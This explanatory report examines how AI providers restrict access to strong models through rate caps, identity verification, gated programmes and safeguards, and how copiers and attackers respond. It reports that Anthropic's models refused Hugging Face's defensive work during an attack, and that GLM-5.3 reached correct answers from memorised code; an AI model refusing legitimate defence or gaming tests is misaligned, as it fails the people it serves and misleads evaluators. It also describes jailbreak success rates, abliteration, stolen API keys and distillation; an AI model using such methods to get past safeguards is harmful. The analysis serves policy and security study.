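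After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better than the other student. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report, reports that after further training it still did better only at the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* explains that the further training was reinforcement learning and that the computation was the amount each student could use when answering.

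OpenAI concluded that protecting a model's reasoning may limit the transfer of skills useful for cyberattacks. The results support this for a copier who stops after fine-tuning or can afford to run the student model with long reasoning. A copier with a modest budget for running the student might do just as well with the outputs every customer sees, provided he trains it further. OpenAI used a student trained on visible outputs as its baseline, so the comparison measures what the exact reasoning adds, not how much skill the visible outputs transfer.

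The training tasks, which were ordinary programming and defensive work, matter as much as the result. OpenAI was testing whether such work would make a student model better at cyber tasks in general. A copier who wanted hacking skills could ask only for help with defence, and his requests would look to the provider much like a security firm's.

### How tight a cap would have to be

A cap matters to a competitor if it makes copying so slow that the provider replaces the model first. A reasonable guess is that a provider replaces a model after six months, or 26 weeks. The table gives the weekly cap on requests that would make each kind of copying take six months, for a copier with one account and for one with a hundred.

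| What the copier collects | Requests | Weekly cap, one account | Weekly cap per account, 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand chosen examples | 1,000 | 38 | Less than 1 |
| Two tries at each problem, as in Libon and colleagues' test | 10,462 | 402 | 4 |
| As many worked solutions as DeepSeek used | 800,000 | 30,800 | 308 |
| The largest campaign Anthropic described | 13 million | 500,000 | 5,000 |

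The caps for narrow skills are so low that no provider could sell a useful service under them. An allowance of 38 requests a week is five or six a day, and a developer whose coding agent sends thousands of requests would use up a weekly allowance of 402 within a day.

The estimate for narrow skills may be too low for skills that involve long tasks, because a teacher model that works with tools needs a new request for almost every step. A copier who wanted 10,000 examples of finding and repairing a security hole, at 30 steps each, would need 300,000 requests. To make collecting them take six months, the cap would have to be about 11,500 requests a week. That is less than a tenth of the 144,000 that a busy firm sends at 60 requests a minute through a forty-hour week.

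A provider can slow broad copying with a higher cap. That firm would reach a cap of 30,800 early on Tuesday but would never reach one of 500,000, which would still slow the largest campaign to six months if the copier had only one account. With a hundred accounts, the copier could finish in under two days.

The copiers Anthropic caught used 24,000 accounts. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, put their total at over 16 million interactions, or about 670 per account over the whole of the campaigns. A developer with a coding agent may send more than that in a day. To slow such a copier, the provider would have to apply the cap of 500,000 to all of the copier's accounts combined, which would require knowing which accounts those were.

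## What does verification of a person or organization check?

A provider can try to identify accounts that belong to the same operator by asking customers to prove who they are and limiting how many accounts one identity can open. OpenAI introduced this for its API in April 2025 as Verified Organization.

To be verified by OpenAI, an organization needed someone with a government-issued ID from a supported country, according to *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025). Each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. OpenAI reserved some of its newest models and functions for verified organizations and warned that not every organization would be eligible.

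The 90-day rule limited how fast a group could verify organizations more than how many it could verify in total. Twenty-five people could verify 25 organizations on the first day, 25 more on day 90, and 100 in all by day 270. Verifying all 100 on the first day would have taken 100 people with documents.

According to Techzine, OpenAI said it required verification because a small minority of developers intentionally broke its usage policies, and it wanted to reduce unsafe use while keeping advanced models available to everyone else. Singh suggested that the check might also help against copying, since Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI was investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek took large amounts of data through the API in late 2024. *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, by the research firm Forrester, gives a longer list of likely motives, including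 better enforcement of rate limits and attaching a real name to dangerous requests that get past a model's safeguards. These were an analyst's guesses, but the functions that OpenAI held back suggest that it was concerned about copying.

### What a large budget did not buy

At first, OpenAI let its biggest customers use two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, without verification, but with some features withheld. A customer summarized the rules in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Unverified customers in the three lowest paid tiers could not use the models at all. Unverified customers in Tiers 4 and 5 could use them but did not get summaries of the models' reasoning. No unverified customer could stream o3's answers, that is, receive the text as the model wrote it.

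*Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?* describes a test by a customer in Tier 5, OpenAI's highest tier. His request to o3 for a complete answer worked, but his request for a streamed answer failed with a message telling him to verify his organization. In September 2026, OpenAI's published table still showed customers reaching Tier 5 by paying $1,000.

Spending more no longer got an organization access to gpt-image-1, an image model. A Tier 5 team was refused the whole model in the same way, as a member reported in *Gpt-images-1 403;What are the conditions for requesting this model gpt-image-1?*. For GPT-5, OpenAI returned to a partial restriction in which unverified organizations could use the model but not stream it, according to *Why can non-verified organisations use GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but not stream them?*. OpenAI's 2026 documentation, *Image generation*, tells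 customers that they may need verification before using its GPT Image models.

Several customers complained that they could see no reason to restrict streaming, and a dangerous answer does the same damage if it arrives all at once. One possible reason is that a provider can inspect a complete answer before sending it, while part of a streamed answer has already been sent by the time a problem appears. The restriction on reasoning summaries is easier to explain, since a copier can train a student model on them.

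OpenAI does not apply the check consistently to its strongest models. *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation for its flagship model, lists rate limits by spending tier and does not mention verification. A customer who spends enough may therefore need to show a passport to use one model but not a stronger one, although OpenAI warns that a listed rate limit does not confirm access to a model.

### The rules in late 2026

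By October 2026, OpenAI had divided verification into a business check and an identity check. Some products require both, but advertising requires only the business check. OpenAI had also replaced the 90-day rule with a stricter limit of one account or organization per person, and repeated attempts may lead to blocked access. The group of 25 people could now verify at most 25 organizations, however long it waited. The limit also applies to honest consultants, so one who runs two companies can verify only one of them.

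Anthropic started checking the identity of some Claude users in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic explains in *Identity verification on Claude* that users may be asked to verify when they access certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted that Anthropic had not specified which uses trigger a check. The vagueness makes it harder for abusers to prepare for a check, but it also prevents developers who depend on Claude from preparing.

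| | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI, October 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives proof | A person, for an organization | A person, a business or both | A person, alone or for a business |
| Limit on one identity | One organization every 90 days | One account or organization | None stated |
| After a failed check | Existing models remain available | Existing access remains; no manual override | Several attempts, then a help form |

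Google's published conditions for moving up the Gemini API's tiers are payments and waiting times, with no identity document among them.

### What each step establishes

Suppose Ines Varga, the security tester, goes through OpenAI's checks. She may first have to add a payment method, as the customer who described the process on the forum had to even though he already had credit. OpenAI then sends her to Persona, an outside company that checks identities for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

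The user photographs her passport with her phone. Persona compares the information on it with official databases and with whatever else she has supplied, according to the company's description, which a customer quoted in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*. If everything matches, the document is probably genuine and its details belong to a real person, but someone with a stolen passport could still pass this step.

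The selfie guards against the use of stolen documents. Persona's software looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, not a photograph or a recording, and compares the face with the portrait on the document. A thief would usually fail this check, but a student paid by a reseller to take the selfie would pass, since the document and the face are both hers.

For the business check, Ines supplies the firm's registered details and, if OpenAI asks, supporting documents. She may also have to show that she is authorized to act for the firm. OpenAI can compare this information with business or tax registers to confirm that the company exists and that Ines may act for it. A company registered last month to buy API access could pass the same check.

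OpenAI also asks what the organization does or how it intends to use the service, and mostly has to take the customer's word for it. A criminal can write "security testing" as easily as Ines, for whom it is true. The answer may be useful later, if OpenAI sees that a company that said it translates menus is asking for help breaking into servers.

### Who uses the account afterwards

None of these steps establishes who will send the requests. Once Ines has passed, her two colleagues can use the firm's API keys, and so can anyone who steals one. If she builds an app on the model, thousands of strangers whose identities OpenAI hasn't checked may use the model through her account.

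OpenAI tries to control end users through the developers who serve them. Developers can attach a safety identifier, a code for one end user, to each request. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company blocks an identifier from its models when it is highly confident of a violation, and it currently can't reverse the block. It expects the developer to stop the blocked user from opening another account. If violations continue, the developer's whole organization can lose access. This gives an honest developer a strong reason to monitor users, but a dishonest one can invent a new identifier for every request.

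Services that resell access create the same gap on a larger scale. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access*, from November 20, 2026, OpenAI requires its review and approval for services that let other people use its models directly. One example is a router, which passes each request to one of several companies' models. The operators must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards and investigate suspected misuse. An app that only uses a model in its own features does not need this approval.

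Someone else can also use an account after its owner has been verified. OpenAI now requires vetted security researchers, who get cyber functions that ordinary accounts lack, to log in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes proving identity once from protecting later logins. The key makes it much harder for a thief to take over the account with a stolen password, but the owner can still lend the key to a friend.

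Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, made a broader criticism in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025). She called verification a "baby step" and said that companies relying on a front-door lock would get a false sense of security. She is right if verification is their only control, though it does at least give the provider a name.

### How this compares with a bank's checks

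Forrester connected OpenAI's check with the know-your-customer rules that governments impose on banks to make money laundering harder. A bank has to establish who its customer is. If the customer is a company, the bank usually also has to identify the people who own or control it. American rules have generally set the ownership threshold at 25 percent. The bank then has to watch for transactions that don't fit what it knows about the customer and report suspicious ones to the authorities.

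OpenAI's verification resembles the first stage of this process. The later stages matter at least as much, because a money launderer with a genuine passport looks like any other customer until they start moving money. AI companies also monitor what their customers do, but they write most of their own rules, and a customer they refuse has no regulator's standards to compare the decision against.

Customers also risk less by lending out an API account than a bank account. Lending out a bank account exposes the customer's own money and may be a crime, while lending out an API account risks a ban and perhaps some credit, which the borrower can pay for in advance. Criminals still recruit people to lend them bank accounts, often enough that police have a name for these people, money mules. AI accounts are therefore probably no harder to borrow.

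### Country and ownership

A provider may want to know where a customer is or who controls it, as well as whether it is real. RTÉ reported in 2025 that OpenAI's products were unavailable in China, and that some users there reached American chatbots through a VPN (virtual private network), a service that can make a connection appear to come from another country. A document check is harder to evade this way than a check on the connection, but a passport shows citizenship rather than location, and the person's employer may be in a different country.

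OpenAI also accepts documents from over 200 countries, according to Singh. That count must include territories, since the United Nations has only 193 members. The rule will therefore exclude few people by nationality. OpenAI accepts residence permits too, so a person's right to live somewhere may count as well as their citizenship.

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional ban to any organization whose ownership subjects it to control from a restricted region such as China, wherever the organization operates (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). This includes any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. Anthropic said it made the change because companies from restricted regions were still using its services through subsidiaries in other countries. It argued that Chinese law could force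 such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could also use Claude to develop their own models through distillation. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company 36 percent of the software firm, below the threshold. But it controls the holding company, which controls the firm, so Anthropic's wider test of control should cover the case.

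The rule is hard to apply. Anthropic asks organizations for a legal name, an address and a registration number, and the Singapore firm could give all three truthfully. To find the owner in Beijing, Anthropic would have to trace the holding company's shareholders, possibly in a country whose register doesn't publish shareholders' names. The owner could also put the shares in a friend's name. The rule is probably most effective against large companies with lawyers and reputations, which are unlikely to sign a false statement about their ownership to get a subscription. The laboratories that Anthropic later accused of copying Claude used fraudulent accounts.

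### Faces, refusals and missing documents

Many developers objected to giving their passports and face scans to a company they had never chosen to deal with. One developer in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* listed what Persona's terms covered, including marital status, facial biometrics and tax forms, and worried about what would happen to the data if Persona went bankrupt or was hacked. Terms written for all of Persona's clients may cover more than any one client collects, so the list does not show that OpenAI wanted customers' marital status. The worry about hacking is better founded, because a customer can change a stolen password but not their face.

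Another customer thought the check broke an Oregon law on driver's licences, and posted the law's text. The law restricts businesses that read the magnetic strip or barcode on a licence, and photographing a licence may not count. The law also lets a business read the code to verify the identity of someone who isn't paying in cash, but a business that does so may not store the information. The complaint is therefore weaker than the customer thought, though a vendor that reads the barcode and keeps the data might be breaking the law.

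Anthropic has answered the privacy objection in more detail than OpenAI. It says that Persona holds the documents and selfies, that their contract restricts what Persona may do with them, and that Anthropic does not train models on them. Anthropic's staff can look at the records when needed, such as to review an appeal. These limits are sensible, but one vendor still holds images of both companies' customers, which makes it a more attractive target.

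Some people minded the check much less, including one customer in *New GPT Image Model in the API* who finished in under a minute and found it only marginally more invasive than showing identification in a shop. The complaints come from people annoyed enough to post on a forum, so they show how the check can fail but not how often it does.

These failures can halt a customer's work. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, Mike L. (2025) wrote that he passed Persona's check on August 8, 2025, but OpenAI then refused him without giving a reason or allowing a second attempt. He said he was a customer in the highest tier and that his projects stopped. His case shows that there are two decisions. Persona decides whether the person is who they claim to be, and OpenAI then decides, in a way customers can't see, whether it wants that person or organization to have the model.

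Other customers failed the first one for trivial reasons. A customer called ryanlldridge submitted a screen capture instead of a photograph of the physical document, and someone replied on the forum that a rejected attempt can make an organization ineligible to try again. Others found that their link to Persona had expired and that OpenAI's site kept giving them the same one. When one of them wrote to Persona, the company referred him back to OpenAI.

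People without a physical identity document can also be turned away. A customer in Poland said that he kept his identity card and driving licence on his phone, as the country's system allows, and OpenAI would not accept them. Persona says it can check mobile driving licences, so the obstacle seems to be OpenAI's policy. In late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic still refused digital documents.

OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* gives compliance and security as the reasons for verification and says that OpenAI can't make exceptions. OpenAI also says that nobody can manually override a result and that it won't give further details of a decision, though some customers may get a chance to retry or appeal. Secrecy has some justification, because an explanation would teach a fraudster what to change next time, but this reason is weak when the problem is an expired link or a blurry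 photograph. Anthropic lets users try several times and then offers a form for asking staff to look at the problem, so a provider can correct such mistakes without publishing its criteria.

Wrongful refusals matter more because abusers are, as OpenAI says, a small minority. If 1,000 of 100,000 applicants were abusers and OpenAI wrongly refused 2 percent of the rest, it would refuse 1,980 honest customers, almost twice the number of abusers. Letting refused customers keep their existing access makes these errors less harmful and is probably the best feature of OpenAI's policy, but it also lets refused abusers go back to the older models.

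For a small business, the uncertainty can be worse than the check. A solo startup developer wrote in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* that he was now making sure he had alternatives to OpenAI, even though they would take up his time. Someone trying to copy a model can also turn to another provider if one refuses them.

### Has abuse fallen?

OpenAI and Anthropic don't give figures for abuse before and after verification on the pages where they explain their checks. OpenAI's phrase "a small minority" describes the problem the check was supposed to reduce, so it doesn't show whether the check worked.

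A drop in banned accounts after April 2025 would not show whether verification reduced abuse of OpenAI's models. Abusers might have given up, but they might also have borrowed better identities and become harder to detect, or moved to OpenAI's older models or to another company. A fair test would track the same kinds of abuse across verified and unverified accounts, including on the models that OpenAI left open to everybody.

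OpenAI's rollout offered a rough version of this test. For a time, unverified customers in Tiers 4 and 5 could use o3, while customers in lower tiers needed verification. OpenAI could compare how often each group broke its rules before and after the model's release. Because the groups differ in size and spending, it would have to compare the change within each group instead of the totals. It would also have to account for customers who avoided verification by buying enough credit to reach Tier 4, which cost $250 in OpenAI's later table.

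## Who gets the strongest models, and on what terms?

A provider may still refuse its strongest model to customers who have proved their identity, because it may not want them to have all the model's capabilities. It can give access only to a few chosen organizations, or it can release several versions, so that the public version refuses requests that the version for approved customers will carry out. The first approach is safer, because people can't trick a model they can't reach. But it also prevents honest customers from using the model for harmless work, and the provider loses those sales.

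Toby Shevlane gave the general idea its name in *Structured Access* (2022). AI researchers had been arguing about whether to publish their models, and he proposed that developers keep control of their models while letting people use them. This requires developers to restrict what people can do with a model and stop them from getting around the restrictions by altering or reverse engineering it. Shevlane thought cloud services suited this much better than software running on the user's own computer. Everything a provider sells through an API is structured access in this broad sense, and gated access is its strictest form.

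### A model that Anthropic did not sell

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Selected organizations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software.

Anthropic worried mainly about exploits, which are working attacks that use a software vulnerability. Building an exploit is usually harder than finding the vulnerability. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack, then join them into a complete one. On CyberGym, a test built from real software vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

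The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure does not measure how many were fixed.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes the argument that the restriction was unnecessary because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch caused no catastrophe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

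GPT-5.5's quiet launch is weak evidence that Anthropic was too cautious. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026, so the public probably didn't get everything GPT-5.5 could do either. Still, Anthropic could not keep this level of skill to its chosen partners for long, because a rival soon had it too.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic then changed its approach. Baptista and Chen describe the later Mythos model as a version of Claude Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards removed, available only to vetted organizations. Everybody else can buy Fable, so Anthropic no longer has to withhold a model's writing and ordinary programming abilities from the public to prevent criminals from using it for hacking.

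The weakness of this arrangement is that the public version also has the dangerous skills. Someone who gets past Fable's safeguards has a model close to Mythos in hacking ability. The restriction is therefore only as strong as those safeguards, a problem Mythos Preview did not have because it had no public version. Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques that often got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. That is encouraging, but Anthropic ran the test on its own product, and a determined attacker would try more than simple techniques.

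Governments can also decide who gets a model. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. Customers lost access even if they had met all of Anthropic's conditions. Anthropic has since put the model back on sale.

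### How Daybreak works

Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, was previously called Trusted Access for Cyber. Its two levels, Blue and Red, mainly change how often certain models refuse. The details below come from OpenAI's *Troubleshooting OpenAI Daybreak*.

Ines Varga, the security tester, has already passed OpenAI's ordinary checks. To get Blue as an individual, she must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, a set of stricter login rules that require two secure ways of signing in. At least one has to be a physical security key that meets OpenAI's technical standard, and a passkey saved on her phone doesn't count. She can start Daybreak's identity check only after meeting these requirements. If she later turns the setting off or no longer has a qualifying key, she can lose her approval and has to verify again.

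Good account management can keep a small firm from using the individual route, because Advanced Account Security doesn't work with accounts that a company manages centrally or with accounts on an internet domain that a company has verified and claimed. If Ines has set up her firm's accounts in either of these ways, she has to apply for access as an organization, which is a separate process.

To use Daybreak through the API, an owner of the organization has to turn it on for a particular project, which can't be the default one. The organization's software then has to specify Daybreak in each request. This seems sensible, because an organization may use the same models for customer service and for breaking into test servers, and only the second job needs fewer refusals.

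| Access | What OpenAI requires | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Payment, and verification for some models | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue, for an individual | Paid plan, identity check, Advanced Account Security, hardware key | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; Astra keeps its standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Red | Separate approval | Fewer refusals from Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra; access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
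| Daybreak Red with approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Approval for that model and a list of permitted internet addresses | GPT-6 Cyber |

OpenAI requires Ines to own the systems she tests or have explicit permission to test them. None of the checks in the table shows whether a client gave that permission.

Even after approval, OpenAI may block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model, and the model itself may refuse. This can happen when a request is too ambiguous or looks like part of an attack, as security testing often does. Ines can complain to OpenAI's support staff about a wrongly blocked request.

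### Astra's public and restricted versions

OpenAI put its tightest restrictions around GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

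In one of OpenAI's tests, experts had Astra work on a hardened browser. Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox, the sealed compartment in which web pages run, and then ran commands on the computer. The victim only had to open a file in the browser.

OpenAI released Astra with its safeguards on 3 September 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the testers who got the unrestricted cyber functions included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted access programme, and that OpenAI would not name them. OpenAI said it would then widen access through Daybreak Blue. It was still working on this in November, and Blue customers who wanted fewer refusals had to use Sol or Luna.

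The public version of Astra resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model past its safeguards, better than earlier models, but not completely. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

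The real odds should be lower, because OpenAI also screens requests with classifiers and watches accounts for abuse. Repeated attempts can make an account look suspicious, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a stricter setting in which Astra refuses a broader range of requests from users flagged as high risk. So Astra treats customers in at least three ways, and a customer's access can become more restricted as well as less.

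### Biology

Anthropic now thinks biology needs the same treatment. Its safety staff found customers using Claude to study new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. A classifier can't reliably tell which one a customer wants, so any setting that blocks people trying to make poisons also blocks legitimate drug researchers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. In 2025, OpenAI described plans for a similar programme that would give vetted life-science institutions less restricted versions of its models.

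The argument about classifiers is convincing, but vetting may work less well in biology than Anthropic hopes. A security tester can show a contract with the target's owner, while a biologist who asks about a toxin can usually show only where they work. In a 30-day sweep, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science, at institutions of states it considers adversarial. An employment check would pass these researchers because they are real scientists at real institutions. A provider that wanted to exclude them would have to do so by country, and Anthropic says they already use relays to get around its country rules.

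### Do the restrictions hold?

The best evidence so far is Anthropic's account of the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which ranged from espionage to dating scams. The cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos apart from one case of illicit distillation. Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil either Mythos model.

This comparison is unequal, though it seems to favor gated access. Fable went on sale only in June and was then suspended for a time, so abusers had much longer to use the other models. Mythos has few users, all chosen by Anthropic, so few cases of abuse would be expected whether or not the selection process works. The cases are also only those that Anthropic noticed and thought worth publishing, so nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from them.

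Anthropic says that Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, tried to distil Fable's cyber skills and gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards therefore seem to have worked, but the copying moved to less protected models.

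Stealing an approved user's API key is probably the easiest way into a restricted model. Anthropic describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who took AI API keys from companies they broke into. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. They were using an ordinary Claude model, but if the key's owner had been approved for a restricted one, they could have used that too.

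A hardware key doesn't stop someone from using a stolen API key, because software sends the API key automatically and nobody touches a device. OpenAI's list of permitted internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber would block a thief on another network, even with a valid key. OpenAI's instructions mention such a list only for that model, so a stolen key may be more useful for the rest of Red.

### Defenders who are refused

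In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini reported that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, but the models refused, and the company said it had to use an open Chinese model instead. Its requests probably looked like an attack themselves, because investigating a break-in means handling the attacker's code. A defender in the middle of an attack can't wait for a provider to review an application for access.

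OpenAI accepts that its limits on Astra will stop some legitimate defensive work. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, defended the limits, arguing that the same capabilities without safeguards could make attackers more effective, according to Axios. OpenAI has promised to adjust the safeguards and widen access.

Whether Matin's answer is good enough depends on which models attackers can already get. The restriction is worth inconveniencing some defenders if attackers have nothing as good as Astra. But if they have something almost as good, it mostly affects people who obey it, and a small firm without Red has to defend its clients with a weaker model while attackers use whatever they can download.

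Customers can also be denied access for reasons unrelated to their honesty. After finding a technical error in its verification process, OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access. It apologized and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Daybreak isn't available in every region, which excludes some researchers regardless of their qualifications.

Some defenders may not need the restricted models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed its system outperformed Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells that system, so its claim needs outside confirmation.

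### How far behind are the open models?

How long gated access matters depends on how soon an open-weight model matches the gated one. Recent estimates put that delay at four to seven months.

AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks by finding the closed model whose performance an open model matched and comparing their release dates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that Epoch AI compiles from cyber tests. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has assessed several Chinese models. CAISI (2026) matched GLM-5.2, released in June, with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. NIST estimated a lag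 of about four months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag in cyber skill |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Leading open models | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
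| NIST, as reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 lead to different conclusions about whether it had caught up with Mythos Preview. Z.ai, as Zhipu is known outside China, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. NIST's estimate of a four-month lag goes back to mid-April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so on that estimate the open model had roughly caught up. Barry's estimate of six to seven months goes back to between mid-January and mid-February, before Mythos Preview came out, so on that estimate Anthropic's partners still had an advantage when GLM-5.3 arrived.

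### What GLM-5.3 can do

Direct comparisons of the two models don't settle the disagreement. Anthropic ran both on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). If the attempts were independent, chance could easily produce a gap of six. On a harder set of 100 tasks that Anthropic built, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

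The newer Mythos 5 is further ahead. By Z.ai's unverified figures, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. Irregular, a security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that each required many dependent steps. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate assessment with somewhat different tests, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten.

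Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill comes from memory. Irregular also planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, code the model remembered from training contributed to the answer, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original file can find a planted vulnerability by comparing the two versions, but this won't help it find a vulnerability that was already in the original. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the problem makes the absolute scores less reliable as measures of skill but has less effect on the comparison between open and closed models.

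GLM-5.3 also has almost no effective safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the test, and the model refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. Anthropic's researchers also used abliteration, which changes a model's weights to suppress its refusals, and the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. CAISI points out that users who run any open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

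Anthropic's cheapest example used a smaller model in the same family, GLM-5.3-Flash. Researchers gave it public information about a recently disclosed hole in Chrome and another known flaw, and it combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of model run time, and cost $20.40. An attacker who can do this doesn't need a model that finds unknown holes, as long as some victims are slow to install updates.

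Z.ai delayed publishing its new model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI describe their joint evaluation of Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A delay of one or two weeks gives evaluators time to measure a model but leaves software makers little time to fix vulnerabilities.

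### Where the skill came from

Anthropic claims that Zhipu (Z.ai) got part of GLM-5.3's cyber skill by distillation. It says Zhipu's researchers turned public lists of vulnerabilities into hacking puzzles, collected solutions from the top model of another American company, which Anthropic doesn't name, and then used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade those solutions. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security firm Graphistry had suggested in June that the earlier GLM-5.2 was distilled from American models, and Zhipu didn't respond to a request for comment.

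Z.ai attributes the improvement to further reinforcement learning on the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Both explanations could be true, because reinforcement learning needs tasks and a grader, and Anthropic says Z.ai used American models for both. The tests by CAISI and Irregular measure what GLM-5.3 can do but can't show where it learned it. Anthropic is better placed than most to know because it can see the requests that reached its own servers, but it also competes with Z.ai.

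If Anthropic is right, restricting Mythos did little to stop the copying, because Zhipu learned from models on general sale. Anthropic also says its own research found that a student model could gain dangerous cyber or biological skills from a teacher's answers even when those answers contained little about those subjects. If so, a provider that wanted to keep such skills from copiers would have to protect the reasoning of all its capable models, not only the version that answers hacking questions.

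### What a few months buy

The value of a head start depends on how fast people can repair software. Suppose a software maker needs 90 days to fix a reported security hole, and its customers need another 30 days to install the fix. With Z.ai's two-week delay, GLM-5.3's weights were due about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Only the holes that defenders reported in the first 23 days would have been closed by then.

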